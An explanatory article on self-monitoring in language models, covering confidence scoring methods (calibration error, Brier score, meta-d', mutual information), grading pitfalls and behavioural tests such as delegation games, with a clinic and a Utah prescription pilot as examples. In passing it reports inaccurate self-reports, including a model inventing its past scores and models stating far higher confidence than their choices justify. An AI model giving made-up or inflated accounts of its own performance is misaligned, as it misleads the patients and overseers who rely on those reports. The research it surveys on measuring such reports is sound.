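# Self-monitoring in language models and how it can be verified

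## What does it mean for a language model to monitor itself?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A model monitors itself if it tracks something about its own state or performance, such as whether the answer it just gave is likely to be right, and this tracking shows in what it reports or does. Psychologists call the same ability in people metacognition. AI researchers have used the word since about 2023 but don't agree on what it covers. In their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found researchers using the word when a model assesses its own competence, when it can change strategy as a task changes, and often when it just rereads and revises an answer.

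### A clinic and a 90% answer

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to answer patients' questions about their medicines. A patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the assistant gives an answer with a stated confidence of 90%. A nurse currently reads every answer before it goes out. Because this is slow, the manager proposes sending answers with a stated confidence of 90% or above straight to patients. Should the clinic agree?

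That depends on four things that are easily confused. Capacity is whether the 90 tracks anything about the model, or whether the model wrote it because careful-sounding assistants tend to write numbers like that. Reliability is whether the number is accurate for this clinic's patients and questions. Verification is whether an outsider can confirm this without relying on the model's own report. Accountability is about who has to justify the decision to stop checking, and put things right if a patient is harmed.

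A model can do well on capacity and still be too unreliable for the clinic. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. On the original questions, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was right 83% of the time and stated an average confidence of 81%, so its average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. The team then replaced the correct option in every question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 picked one of the remaining wrong options 81% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 69%, so it did respond to the change, but by much too little. The test is somewhat unfair to the models, since a question may still contain plenty of information after its right answer is deleted, and a model could reasonably reject the replacement option. Even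 so, a clinic that had checked only the first set of results would have had little warning of the second.

A good average can also hide cases where a model is overconfident. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested whether a small model, gpt-4.1-nano, could tell probable Alzheimer-type decline from the cognitive effects of depression in 45 invented cases, each worded three ways. Where a case had a right answer, the model found it 93.5% of the time, and it was more confident when right than when wrong. But in cases with moderate signs of Alzheimer's and some conflicting signs of depression, it was right 44% of the time at 73% confidence. This result comes from only nine trials built on three cases, so the exact figure means little, but the pattern should still concern clinics whose patients are mostly old and often depressed.

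Utah already offers a real case of verification and accountability. Since January 2026, the state has let an AI service called Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Under the pilot's design, doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. This is the clinic manager's proposal on a larger scale. The company says its system agrees with human doctors 97% of the time. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a physician's column, points out that this figure is the company's own and that the state has only now begun to review the results, through ten volunteer clinicians. The 97% may well be right, but until somebody independent has checked it, patients have only the company's word. The clinic with the 90% assistant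 has even less to go on, because it has only the model's own report.

A better confidence score would not settle who is legally responsible for a mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service and leaves patients' legal remedies in place. It also commits the state's licensing division not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled. The company's terms of service, meanwhile, cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to Nonalgorithmic.

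The clinic could also do without a self-monitoring model. It could keep a table of how often the assistant has been right about each class of drug, and release answers only for the classes with an excellent record. The table might predict errors well, an auditor could recompute it, and the manager could sign for it, all without the model tracking anything internally. So a model that can monitor itself may still fail these three tests, which a crude signal can pass without any self-monitoring.

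### Monitoring and control

The usual terms for describing self-monitoring come from *Metamemory*, in which the memory psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) divided mental processes into two levels. The object level carries out tasks such as recalling a word or learning a list. The meta level holds a running model of the object level, which has no such model of the meta level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta level starts, continues or stops what the object level is doing. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. A student who notices that she does not yet know a word is monitoring, and when she goes back to study it for another minute, she is exercising control.

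Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no influence on it. For example, an assistant might report being 40% sure of an answer and send it anyway. They also described the reverse, a mechanism that issues commands but gets no feedback, such as an assistant that rereads every answer twice, however easy the question.

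A safety rule can change what a system does without requiring the system to monitor itself. Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, includes what the Utah Department of Commerce calls "hard stops", which require the AI to hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania or pregnancy, among other things. These rules are sensible, but their triggers are facts about the patient rather than the system. Doctronic's rules come a little closer to self-monitoring. Its system must hand over cases that are complex or contain conflicting information (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), and judging a case too complex is partly judging what one can handle. In work on language models, "control" usually means acting on the results of self-monitoring. Liu and colleagues have the system plan, change strategy or shift effort because of what its monitoring has detected. In the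 clinic, that would mean an assistant that withdraws a shaky answer or asks the nurse.

Nelson and Narens also treated people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, a view that carries over well to machines. On this view, researchers examine self-reports as a student of optics examines a telescope, to learn where they are accurate and where they are distorted. The distortions can be large. In an experiment by Nelson and a colleague, people told to keep studying each item until they were sure of getting it right later recalled 49% of the items. Similarly, the assistant's "90% sure" is a reading from an instrument of unknown quality. Researchers can study what it correlates with before deciding whether it reflects any inner observation.

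### How a language model produces an answer

An ordinary language model is not built with a separate meta level. It first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer updates every token's list, using the lists for the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. It can encode the meaning of a word, the topic and tone of the passage, and possibly some indication of how much the model has learned about the subject.

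At the end of the stack the model converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If ℓ_k is the score of option k, then its probability is

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. Take a multiple-choice question on which the letters A to D have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. The probabilities come out at about 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. The natural logarithm of the first, about −0.21, is the log-probability of answering A. Every answer comes with such numbers whether or not anybody asks the model how sure it is. They are probabilities of pieces of text, however, and not of truth. A model that divides its probability between "ibuprofen" and the brand name "Advil" will look undecided when it has only two names for one drug.

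The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. By the time the model writes "90% sure", its answer is already part of the input. The patient can't tell from the number how the model arrived at it. The model might have used the hidden states that produced the answer, which are still available when it processes later tokens. Or it may have judged the question and answer much as an outsider would, and found that they look plausible together.

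### Three things to monitor

When a model says it is "90% sure" of its advice about ibuprofen, it is most naturally read as judging whether the advice is correct. Correctness here depends on pharmacology, and we can check the model's confidence by comparing many such statements with an answer key. A model can make this kind of judgement after answering, or beforehand by estimating whether it would know the answer. A model that is good at one may not be good at the other. Nelson and Narens reported that, in people, even three kinds of forward-looking judgement about learning and memory do not correlate highly with one another.

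A model might instead monitor its current internal state. "I was torn between two answers" is a claim about the model's hidden states and probabilities, so it can't be checked against a textbook. Researchers can check it by examining the model's internals or altering them. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic inserted activation patterns representing particular concepts into models and asked the models whether they noticed anything. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), the models could at least sometimes detect and describe the insertions.

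Self-monitoring also covers the model's own conduct. If the assistant writes "I checked your latest blood test before answering", the claim is true only if it did check, and a log of the files it opened is usually enough to find out. The claim can be false even if the advice is good.

A model's stated confidence can be checked against whether its answer is correct and against the probability it gave that answer. Llama 3, a small model whose weights anyone can download, did badly on both when Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions with the correct options deleted. It stated an average confidence of 97%, but the probability it gave to the letter it chose averaged 28%, barely above the 25% that each of four equally likely options would get. The 97% was far too high as an estimate of correctness, since the model seldom chose the one acceptable option, and it was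 just as poor as a description of the model's own output probabilities. Another model could fail in only one of these ways, for instance by accurately reporting that its probabilities strongly favour a wrong answer.

### Using a state and representing it

A model has privileged access when its report uses information about its own state that nobody could recover from the input alone. Suppose researchers run a model twice on the same text and alter its hidden states in one of the runs. If the model correctly reports that something is off in that run, it cannot have inferred this from the text, which was the same both times. By contrast, suppose a patient asks an AI assistant about a very rare disease, and the assistant says it is only 50% sure of its answer. That report is useful, but it doesn't require privileged access, because anyone who read the question could have guessed that a model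 would struggle with it.

A language model can use its internal states without observing them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that every computation in a language model runs over hidden states, so reading one is little evidence of introspection. When a model labels a film review "negative", for example, it reads its hidden states, but the label describes the review. This is first-order computation, in which the model uses a state to do a task. In second-order computation, one of the model's states represents another as a state of the model, with content such as "my answer was a guess". Singh and colleagues compare this to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a "reflective" program, which can also obtain a description of those values and act on that description.

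An intermediate case of self-monitoring would be a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a hidden state passes some threshold. The rule might be very accurate, and it has privileged access because it uses information that is not in the text. But it represents nothing about the alteration, just as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without representing anything about the fire. A clinic may need only an accurate detector. Someone who wants to accept a model's explanation of its own reasoning without checking it needs the model to do more than this, and researchers disagree about which experiments could show that it does.

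The definitions above don't require consciousness. They concern only where a report gets its information, what it represents and what the model does with it. This sets aside the debate Quanta Magazine describes, in which some philosophers and psychologists think introspection is closely related to consciousness and others consider it an elaborate illusion. Nazzal likewise leaves aside whether models have "true" metacognition in a philosophical sense and measures how their confidence behaves.

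## How is the quality of a model's confidence scored?

Researchers score a model's confidence by assigning a number to how confident it was in each answer, grading each answer as right or wrong, and combining the two with a formula. Any choice made in these steps can change which of two models appears better at self-monitoring.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a number is to ask for one. The prompt tells the model to add a figure from 0 to 100 to its answer, which is how the clinic's assistant comes to write "90%". Researchers can also put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If three runs out of four advise against ibuprofen, the confidence in that advice is 75%. Or they can use the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Multiplying these probabilities together would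 make long answers look less likely than short ones, so researchers usually average over the answer's L tokens:

average log-probability = (1/L) Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1})

A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has an average log-probability of about −0.51, which converts back to a probability of 0.6.

These methods require different amounts of computation. On the classification tasks in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), asking the model to state its confidence as a number took 1.7 times as much computation as getting the answer alone, and sampling four answers took four times as much. Token probabilities require no extra computation, but several commercial services don't release them.

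The methods can also disagree about the same answer, and token probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Average token confidence was 15% when the answer followed the bare question and 73% when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Across five small open models and four sets of questions, the change reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. A claim that either kind is better calibrated is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used to measure token probabilities.

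### Two invented models

A model's accuracy about its own knowledge is not enough to show that it monitors itself. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and always says "yes" when asked whether it knows the answer. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out, this model would look 80% accurate about its own knowledge without monitoring anything.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two invented models to show that a more sophisticated score can go wrong in a similar way. Model A's confidence is always 90%, and it is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and its confidence is 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Suppose each model answers 100 questions.

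The usual score for calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so its ECE is 0, a perfect score. Model B has 80 answers at 95% confidence, all of them right, and 20 answers at 60%, all of them wrong. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, a mediocre score.

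Model B would be more useful to the clinic's nurse. Model A's confidence scores show that about ten of the hundred answers are wrong but not which ten, so she has to read all of them. With Model B, she could catch every mistake by reading only the twenty answers marked 60%. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, compares confidence like Model A's to a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are well calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

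The Brier score does somewhat better. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c_i, written as a fraction, and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. Model A gets 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and Model B gets 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.074, so B wins narrowly. The narrow margin hides a large difference in kind, which appears when we split the score into three parts:

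Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the model's overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. For Model A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.09, and for Model B it is 0.074 − 0.16 + 0.16. All of B's penalty comes from badly chosen confidence values, so relabelling its 95s as 100 and its 60s as 0 would reduce its score on these questions to zero. No relabelling can make A's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because A gives every answer the same label.

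The Brier score also rewards accuracy. If Model A were right 95% of the time and always said 95%, it would score 0.0475 and beat Model B, even though its confidence would still be useless to the nurse.

To isolate the property she cares about, researchers use the type-2 ROC curve. Psychologists call a judgement about the world type 1 and a judgement about one's own answer type 2. To draw the curve, researchers pick a confidence cut-off and work out what share of the right answers lies above it and what share of the wrong answers does. They plot the first share against the second, move the cut-off, and repeat. (A test that only lets a model keep or withdraw its answer, like *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), yields a single point on this curve.) The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with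 ties counting half:

AUROC₂ = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Model A produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Model B scores 1, the maximum. Real models fall in between. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence scored 0.70 on average, while token confidence averaged 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt.

The area depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, so it can't replace a calibration score. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The area is a perfect 1, even though the answers given 99% confidence are all wrong.

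### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

Another weakness of the area under the type-2 curve is that it tends to rise when the task gets easier. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the extreme case of someone purely guessing between two options. The person is right only by chance, so nobody could tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and poor separation reflects the task rather than the person's self-monitoring. Fleming and Lau therefore distinguish metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, from metacognitive efficiency, which is how good that separation is for someone performing at that level on the task.

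Their preferred measure of efficiency comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. Take the task of deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review produces some amount of evidence on a single line. Positive reviews produce amounts that follow one bell curve, negative reviews follow another, and the judge answers "positive" whenever the evidence passes a set point. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′:

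d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

HR is the share of positive reviews that the judge calls positive, and FAR is the share of negative reviews that the judge calls positive. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With an HR of 84% and a FAR of 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

The same picture predicts confidence. Evidence far from the set point should make the judge sure, and evidence close to it should not. Once we know d′ and the set point, the theory fixes the type-2 curve of an ideal observer, meaning one whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer. Meta-d′ runs this calculation backwards: it is the d′ at which an ideal observer would have produced the confidence ratings that we actually see. Dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio:

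M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a model has a d′ of 2 but gives the confidence ratings that an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4 would give, its M-ratio is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the answer and the confidence rating. Liu and colleagues note that the ratio can exceed 1 when the confidence rating uses information that the answer did not. For example, people sometimes realise they have pressed the wrong button just after pressing it.

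Servajean and Servajean want AI researchers to use meta-d′ "whenever possible". They tested three models from 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) on three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Each model did at least 10,000 trials per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the models' confidence ratings reflected much, but not all, of the available evidence.

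For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but the type-2 area did. Across all the models and tasks, the area closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. A researcher who looked only at the area might have concluded that these models monitor themselves better on some tasks, when those tasks were just easier. In one comparison, DeepSeek judging sentiment had a larger area but a smaller M-ratio than Mistral separating speech from writing. The two measures mostly agreed when the models did the same task, so the correction matters most for comparisons across tasks.

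Evidence from people supports using the M-ratio for tasks like these. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on large sets of perception experiments. All the traditional measures, including the type-2 area, depended strongly on how well people did the task, while the M-ratio depended on it only weakly. Rahnev found no perfect measure but recommends the M-ratio as a default. Because the M-ratio divides by d′, it becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, so Rahnev advises using tasks on which people are right more than about 69% of the time.

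### Why open questions need a different measure

Most questions that people ask a chatbot aren't a choice between two answers. For a question such as what to take for a headache, there is no pair of bell curves with a set point between them, so there is no d′ from which to calculate the M-ratio.

Some researchers get around this by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories. Cacioli, who did so in an earlier version of the paper, now argues that this makes the M-ratio meaningless. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio stays near 1 however well the model monitors itself. The remaining variation reflects whether confidence is more spread out among right answers or among wrong ones. In Cacioli's data, this difference in spread had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the models' M-ratios. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know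 What They Know* also rules out meta-d′ for open questions.

Servajean and Servajean concede part of this. They say that researchers can relabel answers as correct or incorrect, but that some of the method's assumptions may then fail, and they ask for caution where meta-d′ does not apply. The two sides agree about two-choice tasks but differ over how bad the workaround is. Cacioli's argument is stronger. Researchers can sometimes tolerate an assumption that is slightly off, but caution cannot fix a ratio whose numerator and denominator measure the same thing.

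Cacioli's replacement is a measure from Dayan that needs no theory of how the answer came about. It starts from entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If a model is right with probability p, the uncertainty about whether any one answer is right is

H(correct) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Seeing the model's confidence may reduce this uncertainty. The size of the reduction is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, I(correct; confidence). Dividing it by the original uncertainty gives normalised metacognitive information:

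meta-I₂r = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

This is 0 for Model A because another "90%" adds no information. For Model B, the uncertainty starts at 0.72 bits and the model's confidence removes all of it, so the result is 1.

Dayan gives a more realistic example, in which a person judged which way a faint striped patch was tilted. The person was right on 855 of 998 trials, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer was right. Of 420 high-confidence answers, 415 were right, and of 578 low-confidence answers, 440 were right. The remaining uncertainty is 0.093 bits in the first group and 0.793 in the second, or about 0.499 on average, weighted by group size. Knowing the person's confidence therefore removes 0.094 bits, or 16% of the original uncertainty. The type-2 area for the same data is about 0.73, so confidence can have a respectable area and still leave most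 of the uncertainty.

The measure can increase when researchers divide confidence into more levels. Dayan considers this a merit, since finer ratings can carry more information, but studies with different numbers of levels are then not comparable. Small samples also inflate the measure, because some pattern always appears by chance. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence numbers 2,000 times and subtracting the information that the shuffled data seem to contain.

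A more serious drawback is that dividing by H(correct) does not fully correct for difficulty. In Dayan's simulations, even an ideal observer scores lower on this measure as d′ falls. Dayan offers another version that does correct for difficulty, but it requires d′, which open questions don't have. So on open questions, nobody can yet cleanly distinguish a model that monitors itself poorly from one whose questions make its errors hard to spot.

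### A finding that came from the marking

Cacioli applied the measure to four small open models: Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 2 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Cacioli used each answer's average log-probability as the model's confidence in it.

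The previous version of the paper reported that less accurate models monitored themselves better on TriviaQA. Confidence became less informative as accuracy rose across the four models, from Mistral, the least accurate, to Gemma, the most accurate. If true, this would have been important, because a clinic choosing the more accurate assistant would also have been choosing the one worse at flagging its own mistakes.

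The finding resulted largely from how a program marked the answers. The program passed an answer if it exactly or nearly matched one on a list of accepted answers. It would pass "Paris" but could fail "The capital of France is Paris". When people judged 1,200 of the answers, they found that the program had failed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models were much wordier than others.

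In July 2026 Cacioli published a corrected version, in which an answer also counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer. Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 43% to 56%, and its metacognitive information fell from 0.33 to 0.21, which moved it from first place to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information went from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions it was zero. With only four models, −0.80 is weak evidence, because a random ordering would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

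Marking errors of this kind add noise and can also bias comparisons between confidence methods. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 141 answers and found that exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Each wrongly rejected answer favours whichever confidence method gave it the lower score. If a method tends to give long answers low confidence, and the marker tends to fail long answers, the method will seem to detect errors when it is only detecting length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that any bias shared by the marker and the confidence method distorts rankings based on the area under the curve. They also tested seven ways of marking answers and found the length bias in practice. Marking by another language model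 was the least affected.

Several of Cacioli's results still hold after the correction. Metacognitive information on TriviaQA varies about twofold between the models, from 0.15 for Gemma to 0.30 for the basic version of Llama 3. It is lowest on science and technology questions for all four models. Raising the temperature makes every model less accurate but, for three of the four, hardly changes how informative its confidence is. The abstract still describes Gemma as the model with the least informative confidence on both collections, but in the corrected figures for Natural Questions, Mistral scores lower than Gemma (0.085 compared with 0.108).

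The most practically important result is how much accuracy improves when a model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident. The basic Llama 3 rose from 48% to 74% correct, a gain of 26 points, and Gemma rose from 63% to 80%, a gain of 17. The four models ranked in the same order by gain as by metacognitive information, which is not very surprising, since both depend on how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. Gemma was still more accurate than Llama 3, so a user who could have only one of the two would do better with Gemma, even though its confidence is less informative.

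The corrected marks still contain errors. Human checks found that 18% of the answers the new program rejects are correct, and this rate still differs between models by a factor of 2.4. Cacioli describes the new values as better than the old ones but not final.

### Stated confidence and round numbers

Cacioli used token probabilities partly because models use very few different numbers when they state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro said exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 favoured 95 and was right on 85% of the questions where it gave that number.

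Models favor multiples of five even on unfamiliar scales. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 0 and 73, at least 71% of each model's replies were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of one model's replies fell well outside the permitted range. These models seem to choose partly among familiar numbers rather than simply converting an internal quantity to the scale in the prompt.

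When confidence values cluster, calibration scores can become unstable, because most bins are nearly empty and a small shift in bin edges can move many answers into a different bin. But the practical effect may be modest. When Kim and Kang switched between ways of estimating calibration error, the gap between stated and token confidence changed by only 0.005 to 0.027.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model they tested had a higher M-ratio. For GPT-5.2 it rose from 0.92 to 0.95. The shorter scale may well help, but their M-ratios can't establish that it does, whereas anyone can confirm the clustering by counting. They calculate meta-d′ by taking the shares of right and wrong answers above a confidence threshold, converting both to z-scores, and subtracting the second from the first. Fleming and Lau call this quantity type-2 d′ and reject it because it assumes that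 confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width. That assumption is badly wrong if the standard theory holds for the answers themselves. Dai and Wang's d′ also compares confidence with correctness, which is the circularity that Cacioli warns about, and one of their three datasets consists of open-ended arithmetic problems.

Clustering can also reverse a ranking of confidence methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues scored five methods using a curve that shows how accuracy improves as a system rejects more of its least confident answers. Agreement among four samples ranked first when they joined the curve's points with straight lines and last when they used steps. Steps are correct because straight lines count cut-offs the method doesn't offer toward its score.

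One proposed repair for stated confidence averages over the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model writes "95", having given 9 a probability of 0.8 as the first digit and 7 a probability of 0.2. If the second digit was certain to be 5, the repaired confidence is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 5 = 91. On a set of film reviews, this method increased the number of distinct confidence values from the open model Qwen3-32B from 8 to 630. This gives an operator many more cut-offs to choose from, but only if the service releases token probabilities. Across four datasets, however, the type-2 area rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, so the finer values barely improved the separation of the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

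## Do models act on what they know about their own abilities?

A model can state sensible confidence numbers without monitoring itself. Its training text is full of people sounding sure about capital cities and unsure about obscure dates, and it can imitate them. A monkey can't say how sure it is, so researchers watch what it chooses instead. Suppose a monkey earns two peanuts for a right answer in a memory test, none for a wrong answer and one for skipping the question. If it skips a question it would have got right, it ends up with one peanut fewer. If it mostly skips questions it would have got wrong, its behaviour tracks its own performance.

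*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this approach to language models in two games. The Delegate Game draws on tests that let an animal opt out when it is uncertain. The Second Chance Game draws on tests in which an animal must anticipate its own future behaviour, for instance by choosing a tool or hiding food for later.

Even a choice that carries a penalty can be explained without self-monitoring. A monkey might skip every faint picture because it has done badly on faint pictures before, and a model might skip any question that looks hard.

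### The Delegate Game

Ackerman tested 17 models that six companies released between February 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model first answered every question alone, which gave a record of what it got right. The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Ackerman also converted each set into the other format, making four sets. Average accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple choice and from 9% to 42% on short answers, so every model had many right and wrong answers to tell apart.

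In the game, the prompt gives the model an imaginary teammate. The prompt lists 50 earlier questions with the model's own answers and shows which ones the teammate got right, but not what the teammate answered. The model then answers each new question or hands it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer a question it has a 70% chance of getting right and hand over one it has a 20% chance of getting right.

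Ackerman measured success by whether models tended to keep the questions they had got right when working alone. The measure was a partial correlation, which shows how closely two things are related after correcting for other factors, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ackerman corrected for each question's subject, length and number of non-letter characters and, for science questions, how difficult people had rated them. Where possible, Ackerman also corrected for the model's own estimate of what share of college-educated people would know the answer. A model that handed over questions only because most people would find them hard would therefore get a low score.

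Many models still showed a statistically significant effect, but it was small. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

This measure may understate what the models can do, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore ran a further analysis on models that release their token probabilities, measuring how evenly each one spread its probability over the answer options when working alone. A model that splits its probability evenly between B and C should be more likely to hand the question over, whichever is correct. In this analysis, the partial correlations reached almost 0.5, which would account for about a quarter of the variation in choices that the other factors left unexplained.

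Surface cues often predicted whether a model would hand over a question at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. But nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted handing over were found in questions on which the models did better than usual. For example, several models were more likely to hand over questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than usual on them.

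A model that knows when to delegate should bring the team's score above what either player would achieve alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and GPT-5 was the most extreme. Its poor result may therefore come more from a tendency not to delegate than from an inability to tell which questions it would get wrong.

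The models' explanations show why Ackerman preferred their choices to their self-reports as evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 put its score on the 50 earlier questions at 22% in a reply where it delegated and at 64% in one where it answered, and it had invented both figures. When Ackerman asked models how likely they were to be right, their replies usually followed surface cues more closely, and their token probabilities less closely, than their choices in the game did.

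A model might also delegate without assessing anything, because "delegate" competes with the possible answers as the next token and could be chosen whenever no answer has much probability. Ackerman tested this explanation by having several models first output only a decision to answer or delegate, then showing them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained.

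### The Second Chance Game

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The prompt contains a question the model has already answered, a claim that its answer was wrong (which may be untrue) and a request for a different answer, but not the earlier answer itself. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would naturally say and then say something else.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, which told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. The score is the extra change in the game as a share of the most that was possible:

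normalised lift = (change rate in game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

Ackerman also checked whether the models were using cruder strategies on the multiple-choice questions. Nearly all the models did better than chance on questions they had originally got wrong, which they should not do if they were picking at random. Most favoured the option they had ranked second when working alone, which they should not do if they were choosing implausible options on purpose. Several spread their probability more evenly during the game, as they should if they were adding noise to their choices. On both sets of questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o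 mini changed their answers more than in the neutral version in a way that none of these strategies explained.

Two further results make it doubtful that even these models predicted their own answers. A model that chose among the four options at random, without knowing its original answer, would change that answer 75% of the time, and every model changed its answer much less often. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, whereas a model that could predict its own answer should be best at avoiding the confident ones. Ackerman acknowledges both points and suggests that models simulate themselves differently from people. A simpler reading is that calling an answer wrong makes the model's preferred option somewhat less likely, which changes the answer only when another option was almost as likely.

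### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* tested 20 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 524 items in six tasks. The items include judging factual claims, learning invented words and deciding which of 0.000999 and 0.00100 is larger. In five of the tasks, the prompt follows each answer with two more questions, or probes: whether to KEEP or WITHDRAW the answer, and whether to BET that it is correct. The main measure is the withdraw delta:

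withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

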